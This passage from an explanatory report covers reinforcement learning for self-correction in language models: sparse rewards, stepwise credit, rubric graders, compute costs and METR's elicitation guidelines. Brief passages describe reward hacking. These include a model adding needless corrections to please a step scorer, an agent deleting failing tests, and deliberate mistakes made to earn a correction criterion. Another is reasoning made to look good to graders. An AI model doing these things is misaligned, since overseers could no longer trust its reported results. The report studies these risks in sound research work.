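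Encouraging variety doesn't necessarily help. Qu and colleagues tried a bonus for less predictable text, a looser clipping rule, and a reward for getting at least one right answer in a group of attempts. The first two made the output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. The last made results worse, because there were still no correct answers to reinforce on the hardest problems.

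### Easier tasks first

A model may be able to learn a skill on tasks it sometimes solves and then use it on harder ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a path-finding puzzle. Several branches lead out from a central point, and the model has to find the route from the centre to a given end point, using only a list of which points are connected. The difficulty depends on the number and length of the branches.

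Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved puzzles with ten branches of ten points each, even after training with a simplified GRPO or any of three methods designed for sparse rewards. When the researchers made half the training puzzles easier, with five branches of five points each, training with the same simplified GRPO enabled the model to solve the hard ones.

Easier puzzles helped only if they required the behaviour that the hard puzzles need. On puzzles with only two branches, the model learned to try two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten. On puzzles whose branches had only two points, it could look up the answer directly, so it didn't learn to backtrack. Neither kind helped with the hard puzzles. A mixture of all the kinds worked, so the researchers recommend including every available level of difficulty. A model trained only on the five-branch puzzles solved about 65%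 of the hard ones, which suggests that most of the improvement came from transfer rather than practice on the hard puzzles.

Qu and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in mathematics. They chose hard problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times and trained it on them with and without easier ones. They also tried supplying the opening of a human-written solution for half the hard training prompts and telling the model to continue from there. They usually chose the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once. The table gives percentages from tests that didn't include the openings.

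| Training problems | Hard problems: pass@1 | Hard problems: pass@16 | AIME 2025: pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 |
| Hard, some with openings | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 |
| Hard, some with openings, and 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 |

The easy problems helped on the AIME but held the model back on the hard set. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, and training most strongly reinforces whatever already earns rewards. In a small experiment with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, but an unrelated one slowed it down a lot. This may explain the disagreement with Prakash and Buvanesh, whose easier puzzles were smaller versions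 of the hard ones. Easier tasks seem to help when they require the same skill as the hard ones, not merely because they are easier.

Ordinary training on the hard problems alone also did much better than the zero-reward argument would suggest, raising pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6%. When tested again, the starting model solved 7.4% of these problems within 16 attempts, and training can build on a few successes once they occur.

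### A head start and the role of backtracking

Training with the openings worked better than fine-tuning on the human solutions, which left pass@1 on the hard set at 2.0% and lowered the AIME score to 33.9%. Qu and colleagues never trained the model to write the openings, so it had to learn something that also helped when it started a problem without one.

They think backtracking made this possible. While continuing from an opening, the model often goes back over earlier steps, so it also practises from points it could have reached unaided. To test this, they told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the supplied text. It then did better on problems with openings and worse on problems without them. This fits their explanation, but the instruction banned useful restatement as well as backtracking, so the test doesn't isolate error correction.

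*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) has the model attempt a problem unaided, then lets it revise its answer with a hint if needed. For the same number of rollouts, this makes at least one success more likely whenever a hinted revision succeeds more often than an unaided attempt. Suppose an unaided attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time and a hinted revision 5% of the time. Eight of each give a 34% chance of at least one success, compared with 1.6% for 16 unaided attempts.

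Hints and openings require someone to know at least part of a solution. Qu and colleagues add that this help may not be enough if the model lacks the necessary knowledge. A model that revises its work after a hint also still has to learn to notice the error without one.

### Rewarding the steps in between

Even when some rollouts succeed, one score at the end doesn't identify the step that led to success. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards for the final outcome, for each reasoning step and for each token. According to them, credit is hard to assign because outcome rewards are sparse, staying at zero until the end.

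Suppose an agent spends four hours changing a program. It introduces a bug in the first hour, finds and removes it in the third, and passes every test at the end. GRPO gives the same positive advantage to the words that introduced the bug and the words that removed it. If the agent repairs a mistake but the rollout later fails for another reason, GRPO makes that repair less likely. These errors in assigning credit tend to average out over many rollouts, but a long task contains more decisions to average over, and each rollout takes more compute.

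A method called VinePPO estimates the value of each step separately. It stops at a point in the rollout, lets the model finish the task several times from there, and records how often it succeeds. The value of a step is the change in this rate:

step advantage = success rate after the step − success rate before the step

If the agent's chance of success falls from 50% to 10% when it introduces the bug, introducing it gets −0.4. If removing the bug brings the chance back to 50%, the repair gets +0.4. This penalises the mistake and rewards the repair even though both are in the same successful rollout. The two cancel out, so deliberately making a mistake and fixing it earns nothing extra, unlike with SCoRe's bonus.

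Prakash and Buvanesh tried this on their path puzzles, with three continuations from each point. On easy puzzles that the model initially solved 20% of the time, VinePPO needed fewer training steps than the simplified GRPO, but each training step took about five times as long. On the hard puzzles, the model learned nothing because every continuation failed, so the success rate was zero before and after each step in an answer.

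They also tried having a more capable model finish the attempts. They tested two such models, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles, and 50% to 60% of the steps received nonzero rewards. Even so, the model in training never solved a hard puzzle, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. The researchers suspect that a step can be useful to the stronger model but not to the weaker one, which can't continue from it as the stronger model does. No official code was available for this method, so the researchers wrote their own, and the failure may partly reflect their implementation.

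It takes less compute to train another network to score each step directly, without finishing the task. But that network learns from a limited set of examples, and reinforcement learning gradually moves the model's writing away from them. Pan and colleagues note that small changes in wording can then change the score substantially. This makes reward hacking easier, which is why DeepSeek said it didn't use such networks on R1-Zero's reasoning tasks. If the network rewards text that looks like a correction, the model can get a higher score by adding unnecessary corrections.

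Models can also cheat automatic checks on final results. A software agent that can edit the tests may delete one that fails instead of fixing the program. Evaluators such as METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, then have to decide how to count the result.

### Graders with written criteria

Many long tasks, such as writing a report or giving medical advice, have no answer key. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a list of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a good reference answer in front of it. Another model then checked each answer against the list. In the simplest version,

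reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind. An answer would earn 2.2/2.9, or 0.76, if it recommended emergency care (essential), used plain language (optional) and avoided a dangerous piece of advice (pitfall), but didn't ask how long the pain had lasted (important). In the version that worked best overall, the grader instead saw the whole list and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

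The team used these scores as rewards in GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with criteria written by physicians, the result was up to 31% better in relative terms than training with a grader that had no criteria. In another experiment, the team trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
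| Grader with no criteria or reference answer | 23.9 |
| Grader with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model's criteria, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8 |
| Model's criteria, written with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Using a reference answer alone produced about two thirds of the improvement over the plain grader, as did using criteria written without one. Using both gave the best result. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than lists written for each question. The method therefore still depends on someone having a good answer, or at least knowing what one should contain.

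GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both during training and in the team's main tests, so some of the gain may come from learning which answers this grader scores highly. That can't explain all of the improvement, because accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, where the questions have known answers, also rose by up to 7% in relative terms.

Criteria can also catch right answers reached by wrong reasoning, a problem Wen and colleagues still found after long training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes work that penalises unsound steps in mathematics, which scoring only the final answer would miss. It also reports that, in one study, combining checkable rewards with criteria worked better than using either alone.

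Gunjal and colleagues didn't count corrected errors, and they limited answers to a few thousand tokens. A criterion for self-correction should compare the work before and after a change, which requires a grader that can tell whether the change was an improvement. A model could satisfy a simpler criterion, such as "finds and fixes its own mistakes", by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it.

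### From tasks with answers to tasks without them

A model might also learn to correct itself on tasks that are easy to check and then do the same on tasks that aren't. The forum post *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* argues for a similar approach for research agents. Human graders would reward good habits, such as updating on evidence and identifying important uncertainties, on questions where they can judge the work. The agents would then have to keep these habits on questions too hard for the graders to judge. Developers could test this by withholding research published after 2020 and measuring how much of it the agents rediscover.

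The argument depends on which habit the model learns. The post acknowledges that the agents might learn to make their reasoning look good to people, which earns the same reward during training and fails when people can no longer spot the errors. One commenter objects that long tasks are hard to train on without frequent feedback, and expects such training to need a lot of data before it generalises. Another warns of work that is subtly bad and hard to distinguish from good work. Neither the post nor the comments include an experiment that settles this.

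*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about transfer between tasks that can all be checked. Its agents play a series of text games with a hidden pattern. In one series, the agent has to guess a number from 1 to 1,000, but the answer is always 137 or 793. An agent that notices this can try those two numbers first.

The team used GRPO to train agents on whole series of games, so an agent could earn more reward by learning from earlier games. The improvement carried over to new patterns and to kinds of games the agents hadn't trained on. Agents that saw only whether they had succeeded in each game transferred this skill more reliably than agents that also saw the right answer. Perhaps richer feedback makes a model depend on information it won't always have.

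Changing strategy after a failed game is related to self-correction, but the agents were told that they had failed. On a task without an answer key, an agent has to recognize its failure on its own. SCoRe's improvement on HumanEval after training on other programming tasks has a similar limitation, because both sets of tasks have automatic tests during training or scoring. None of these experiments shows whether self-correction carries over to work that is hard to check.

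### Human help on tasks of several hours

Agents now complete much longer tasks than the ones in these experiments, but often with help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how the company's researchers used coding agents. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

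OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. It left out cases where the outcome was uncertain, so the figure may be less representative of work that is hard to check. The tasks came from real research use, where people can step in at any time, rather than from a test in which agents had to work alone.

An intervention could be a correction, a new idea or an answer to a question, and OpenAI didn't publish a breakdown. Some agents might have recovered without help if their users had waited. The successes without an intervention include tasks on which the agent made no serious mistake, so not all of them are recoveries.

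Mittal and colleagues' work suggests a more direct way to measure recovery. To separate an agent's skill at gathering information from its skill at using it, they had one agent play the first few games, then gave its full record to another agent. An evaluator could do the same with a long software task by stopping an agent just after a serious mistake and letting it, or another agent, continue from there with no hint that anything is wrong. The share of these runs that succeed would be a recovery rate in the everyday sense. Comparing it with the success rate of runs started just before the mistake would show how much the mistake reduced the chance of success.

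## How much compute reinforcement learning needs

How much compute reinforcement learning needs depends on its goal. A few dozen training steps can be enough to make a model write longer, more accurate answers. Training until the score stops rising can take far more. A model that checks its work also writes more text, so it uses more compute to answer each question. Knowing one of these three amounts of compute doesn't help much in estimating the other two.

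### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training cost

The best-known public figure is for R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues put its reinforcement learning at 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. DeepSeek's own total is about 101,000 hours.

The percentage implies that pre-training took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, which is plausible. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Pre-training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in 2.7 million GPU-hours, each GPU would have to run at about a third of its rated speed, which is realistic for pre-training.

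In FLOP, the share that went to reinforcement learning was probably much smaller than 3.75%. A rough count needs two numbers:

- Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter.
- Learning from that token takes about 6, because the model has to process it again and then work out how each parameter should change.

If R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens, the total compute is about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.4% of pre-training. An average of 4,000 tokens would give 0.2%, and 16,000 would give 0.8%.

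The two percentages differ because chips work less efficiently during reinforcement learning. A model generates its rollouts one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity unused. In many of Khatri and colleagues' runs, 64 of the 80 chips generated rollouts and 16 updated the model. Generation took up 80% of the chips but, by the count above, only 25% of the calculation. GPU-hours are the better measure of what a developer pays, while FLOP are better for comparing calculation across different hardware.

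### An estimate for a 4-billion-parameter model

Most of the experiments on self-correction used far smaller models than R1-Zero. Zhang and colleagues, who used tokens from a trained Qwen3-4B, published enough of their settings for a rough estimate of the compute used to train it.

| Quantity | Value | Source or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 471,040 | 460 steps × 128 problems × 8 rollouts |
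| Tokens per rollout | 3,917 | Median length late in training, applied to every step |
| Tokens in total | 1.85 billion | Rollouts × length |
| Parameters | 4 billion | Rounded, from the model's name |
| Writing the rollouts | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2 FLOP per parameter per token |
| Updating the model | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 6 FLOP per parameter per token, each rollout used once |
| Total | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | |

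The length is the least certain entry. The median was only 521 tokens at the start, so using 3,917 throughout overstates the early steps. If the length had grown in a straight line, the total would be 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. But a few very long rollouts can pull the mean above the median, and the team didn't publish the mean. The count also leaves out the compute used to relate each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with length. Some versions of GRPO process every rollout up to two more times, once to recalculate the model's own probabilities and once with the reference copy. Doing both would raise the total to 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

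For comparison, assume that Qwen3-4B's developers pre-trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the number usually given for the Qwen3 family. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, pre-training took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and reinforcement learning added 0.007% to that. Even with 10 trillion tokens, the addition would still be only 0.025%.

This tiny addition raised the model's accuracy on AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The result supports Aschenbrenner's conjecture that a small amount of reinforcement learning can improve a model substantially, at least in mathematics and for a base model whose developers may already have trained it on reasoning text.

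### How early the gains come

Much of the improvement came near the start of the run. The model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 7.1% at the first step to 41.3% at step 50, then levelled off between 50% and 54% after about 150 steps. The first 50 steps were about a ninth of the run but took less than a ninth of the compute, because early rollouts were shorter.

Some of this gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. The share of rollouts without a valid final answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7%. But accuracy among rollouts with a valid answer also rose, from about 12% at the start to about 52% at step 460, so finishing more often explains only a small part of the gain.

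It is harder to say when self-correction appeared, because Zhang and colleagues counted "Wait" only before and after training. Qwen-2.5-3B improved suddenly after about 31,000 rollouts in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiment, whereas R1-Zero began to use "wait" occasionally only after about two million. These two numbers measure different things, since a model can check its work without writing "wait".

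Error correction may also have no clear starting point during reinforcement learning, because some base models already check their work before it begins. A more useful measure would be the compute needed to raise the share of mistakes that a model corrects from, say, 10% to 50%. Researchers would have to count mistakes and corrections at each checkpoint, which none of these training studies did.

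### Training until the score levels off

Khatri and colleagues studied the later part of training, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all. They wanted to predict how well a long run would do from its early results. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems from a set called Polaris-53K. Every 100 steps, the model answered 1,000 problems that it hadn't trained on, 16 times each. The average share of right answers followed an S-shaped curve:

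R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, and R₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the score has risen halfway from R₀ to A. B determines how steeply the score rises around that point.

With B = 1, the model has made half of the gain at C_mid, 80% at 4 times C_mid and 90% at 9 times. The last few points take by far the most compute. They need less compute when B is larger, as the table shows for B = 1.7, the value that fitted the team's longest run.

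| Share of the possible gain | Compute needed if B = 1 | Compute needed if B = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | C_mid | C_mid |
| 80% | 4 × C_mid | 2.3 × C_mid |
| 90% | 9 × C_mid | 3.6 × C_mid |
| 99% | 99 × C_mid | 15 × C_mid |

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, and it predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The second half followed the curve closely, and the score levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the kind of curve researchers usually fit to pre-training, was fitted to the same data and predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Three shorter runs with identical settings gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so smaller differences between methods are weak evidence that one method is better.

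These hours aren't directly comparable with R1-Zero's because the team used Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, each rated at roughly two and a half times the speed of the H800s used for R1-Zero. Training an 8-billion-parameter model until its mathematics performance plateaued therefore took more chip capacity than all of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. As in many reinforcement learning systems, one program generated the rollouts and another updated the parameters, and the two gave slightly different probabilities for the same token because they rounded numbers differently. GRPO and its variants divide one of these probabilities by the other, so small differences can distort the update. When the team calculated the final layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Without this change,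 a researcher could easily have mistaken the effect of rounding for the limit of the model's ability.

The size of this improvement depended on the rest of the method. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. With this recipe, the extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but it still helped Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. Scout also passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

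Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered scores early in training but raised the score the model could eventually reach. Larger batches had the same effect. Short trials can therefore make the worse method look better. They can also miss slow improvements, like the one Du and colleagues found when they trained a small model for 2,000 steps.

None of this measures how much compute it takes to bring out self-correction in a pure base model. Khatri and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on about 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning, so it had probably learned to check its work before reinforcement learning began. For 8 billion parameters, that fine-tuning takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 26 times the estimate for all of Qwen3-4B's reinforcement learning. They also left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning out of most fits, because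 the score rises quickly there and doesn't yet follow the curve reliably. If reinforcement learning brings out existing habits quickly, it probably does so in the period they left out.

### How pre-training changes the cost

A better base model needs less reinforcement learning to reach the same score. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this with chess, where they could control all the training data and check every move.

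They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. Next, they fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. They ran reinforcement learning from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pre-training. In the range they tested, the scores fitted a simple formula:

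score = f(pre-training loss) + g × log₁₀(C / 10²⁰)

The pre-training loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token in games it hasn't seen. C is the compute for reinforcement learning in FLOP, so f is the predicted score at 10²⁰ FLOP and g is the predicted gain from each tenfold increase in C.

Pre-training affected both terms. Models with a lower loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation as high as 0.99. Models that had seen more tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between g and the logarithm of the number of tokens. As an invented example, if each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points for one model and 10 for another, the first model needs 10,000 times the compute to gain 20 points and the second needs 100 times.

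When pre-training and reinforcement learning shared a fixed compute budget, spending nearly everything on pre-training worked best at small budgets. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The fitted formula gives a best share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million, each at the budget where that size first becomes the best choice.

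R1-Zero's share was much lower, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek used too little compute for reinforcement learning. The chess models had only one task, whereas pre-training has to prepare a language model for many. The formula also applies only while scores are still rising, and the largest chess compute budgets were tens of thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek's.

The best split also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Reinforcement learning clearly raised pass@1, but for the larger models it barely changed pass@16, which additional pre-training often improved more. Changes in which moves the models preferred help explain this. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened right moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a right move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves, making some right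 ones less likely.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters. They pre-trained it mostly on mathematical text, saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and gave each one the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The later checkpoints scored higher and improved faster. This result comes from one small model that, like the chess models, had been trained on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. But it fits Shah and colleagues' finding that OLMo-2 models reflected more as pre-training went on, which would give reinforcement learning more reflection to strengthen.

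### Dividing a fixed budget

Once a developer has decided how much to spend on reinforcement learning, the money can go to writing more rollouts, making more updates or scoring the work more carefully. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared different splits of the same budget. They trained post-trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO and LoRA. For each run they calculated the share of compute that went to updates:

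update share = updates / (rollouts + updates + scoring)

For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best update share was about 72% when a simple rule scored the answers and about 44% when a process reward model judged each step of the reasoning. The reward model had 7 billion parameters, so scoring used a noticeable part of the budget. The lower share therefore doesn't mean that the 3-billion-parameter model needed less learning.

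Training with a process reward model brought little visible benefit on tests with known answers. The best model trained this way solved 71.4% of the 500 problems, compared with 70.8% for the best one trained on final answers alone, a difference of three problems. When another judge rated the quality of the reasoning, models trained with a more even split between rollouts and updates scored higher. Wilhelm and Kao therefore don't claim that any one split is best in general.

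Their result is a particularly poor guide to bringing out rare behaviour, because they used only two rollouts per problem. With a success rate of 1%, only about 2% of pairs contain a success for GRPO to reinforce, compared with about 15% of groups of 16. A model that seldom corrects itself may therefore need a larger share of the compute for rollouts. Group size seems to matter less for models that already succeed fairly often. Khatri and colleagues varied it from 8 to 32 while keeping total rollouts fixed, and their curves hardly changed.

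### The cost of longer answers

Training happens once, but a model that generates longer answers uses more compute every time it answers. Zhang and colleagues' base model generated 3,248 tokens per answer on the AIME problems, and the trained model generated 6,504. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the additional text takes about 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per answer. After about 2.3 million answers, this additional compute would exceed that of the whole training run.

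Only part of the additional text is self-correction. The trained model also works through problems in more detail and stops partway through less often. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that stopping at the first answer would save a lot of compute and reduce accuracy only slightly.

A model that writes longer answers can still use fewer tokens overall if it needs fewer attempts. In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues' trained model solved 19.8% of the AIME problems with one attempt, while the base model needed four attempts per problem to solve 20.8%. Four attempts take about 13,000 tokens, twice as many as one answer from the trained model, and someone still has to pick out the right one. Power sampling avoids the compute needed for training, but it also needs many more tokens per answer.

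The increase can be much larger in commercial models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably developed from it. In his example, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about 30 times as much. At equal length it was only slightly better than Sonnet 3.6, so most of its advantage came from making good use of the extra text. Ord estimates that early reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models, so nearly all of the added cost came from running them. But Anthropic may have changed other things between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone self-correction.

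### Whether reinforcement learning scales badly

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to keep improving a model. He relies mainly on two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. In one, about 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score from roughly 33% to 66%. In the other, 100 times more compute for answering raised it from roughly 20% to 80%. The trend for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times more compute.

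That number depends heavily on how one reads the charts. A rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute would put the jump from 20% to 80% at about 4,300 times. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which would put the same jump at about 7,400 times. Any of these figures supports Ord's main point that training needs many times more additional compute than longer answers do to produce the same improvement.

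Poor returns mattered little while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. According to Khatri and colleagues, the compute used for it grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar amount from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, or only 9%. But a chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggests that reinforcement learning was by then using about as much compute as pre-training. From that point, another tenfold increase would raise the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training, making the model 5.5 times as expensive to train.

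Outsiders can't follow this growth much further. OpenAI removed the absolute numbers from its original o1 charts, and the Grok chart shows only relative sizes. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached the same point. None of the compute studies described here, including his, estimates the training compute of a closed frontier model released in 2026.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, for problems a model can already solve by writing more, improving results through longer answers often takes less compute than more training. It also agrees that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making longer answers useful. But it adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before, however long their answers were, and a comparison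 of slopes on the AIME leaves those tasks out.

Epoch AI also doubts that the slopes will stay the same. They come from a few points on charts for early models, built when OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison of methods, ScaleRL's score rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's. With B = 1.7, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only about five times the compute. This fivefold increase can't be compared directly with Ord's 10,000, because it refers to a share of the gain available to one small model, whose score levelled off at 0.65. But it does show that returns depend heavily on the method and on how close a model is to its ceiling.

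Longer answers also get cheaper over time. To solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell by about two thirds in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year, although it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones. If that rate continues, the extra cost of self-correction at a given level of ability will shrink quickly, but the most capable models will remain expensive to use.

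Ord also argues that a model can learn little from each rollout. In pre-training, every token of text corrects the model's prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens and then receive only a signal of whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that this reduces what a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

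This makes it much harder to teach a model a large body of new knowledge than to change how it uses what it knows. Qwen3-4B's 471,040 rollouts could have provided at most 471,040 bits, or about 59 kilobytes, yet its AIME score nearly doubled. So little information could hardly have taught it much new mathematics, but it could be enough to reinforce the existing habits that lead to right answers. The result favours the view that reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities, but doesn't prove it, because a rule for when to stop and check could be new to the model and still take very few bits to learn.

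## What an elicitation result says about a model's abilities

Before a company releases a model, evaluators measure what it can do. Other people may later give it better prompts, better tools or more training, which can be done for little money. For example, reinforcement learning nearly doubled Qwen3-4B's score on AIME problems. That training would take roughly 500 GPU-hours, or about $1,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, even if the chips ran as inefficiently as R1-Zero's seem to have. An evaluator who worries about misuse therefore has to estimate what the model could do after other people improve it, as well as measure what it does in the test.

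In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) recommends trying to improve a model before measuring it, because someone may steal the model or download it and fine-tune it. Even if that can't happen, thousands of users will try prompts that the evaluator didn't think of. A developer could also have tuned the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. One of METR's own assessments also covered models that didn't exist yet. Before it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain serious risks.

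### Why failure proves less than success

If an attempt to elicit an ability succeeds, the ability can be elicited with the compute that attempt used. If it fails, the evaluator knows only that this method didn't elicit the ability with this compute budget and this reward.

A failed prompt doesn't establish the limit of what a model can be made to do. Prompting for self-correction failed with Huang and colleagues' chat models and with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but after Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini with reinforcement learning, its revisions made its answers more accurate. This doesn't prove that Gemini had the skill before training, because the training may have taught it something new.

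Failed training can mislead in the same way. Prakash and Buvanesh's small model learned to solve the hard path-finding puzzles only when the researchers added easier ones. Sometimes only a small addition is missing, such as the two opening tokens that made Olmo-3-7B much more accurate.

A successful result also needs checking, because the method may have taught the model the skill rather than elicited it, or the model may have memorised the answers. Even a valid result shows only what people with similar resources could achieve. Repeating a training run requires chips, the model's parameters, suitable problems and a way to score the answers. For dangerous tasks, the problems and the scoring method may be harder to get than the chips.

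### Which failures to discount

An evaluator can't try everything, so METR suggests looking at why a model failed and asking how easily someone could fix it. The guidelines sort failures into three types:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. One example is an agent that submits its answer without checking it, although it has plenty of its token budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
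- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that causes trouble on others. An agent that checks every step for mistakes may run out of tokens before it finishes.

Evaluators practise on one set of tasks and take the final score from another. If a spurious failure turns up in the final test, they can repair it and run the task again, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures in the score if they tried to fix the same kinds of failure on the practice tasks and couldn't.

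Failures of error correction fall into all three of METR's categories. Failing to check is a spurious failure, checking too much is a tradeoff, and checking without finding the mistake is a real failure. The experiments with "Wait" suggest that evaluators should be careful about calling a failure spurious. Inserting the word by a fixed rule cut Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy by more than half, so a model that submits unchecked work may not improve when someone makes it check. METR described its categories as informed guesses and hadn't tested whether failures divide this way.

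### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR tried to measure how much an outside team could improve a model after its developer had finished work on it. METR built 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, science questions and rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

An agent consists of a language model and scaffolding, the program that passes it instructions and carries out its actions. METR first kept the scaffolding simple and changed the model, from the GPT-4 base model to the versions OpenAI released in March and June 2023. It then kept the June version and improved the scaffolding. The most elaborate agent had tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. At every step it generated eight possible actions, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one.

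| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffolding | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, simple scaffolding | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, all of METR's additions | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically after competent fine-tuning for this kind of work, although it still expected substantial room for improvement.

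The base model's score is probably too low, because the team spent only a day or two on its prompts. METR had also chosen tasks whose difficulty suited these agents, which can exaggerate differences between them. However, the team could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. The team also skipped some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. The 8 points are therefore what one small team achieved with limited access, and someone with full access to the model might have achieved much more.

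### Converting improvements into compute

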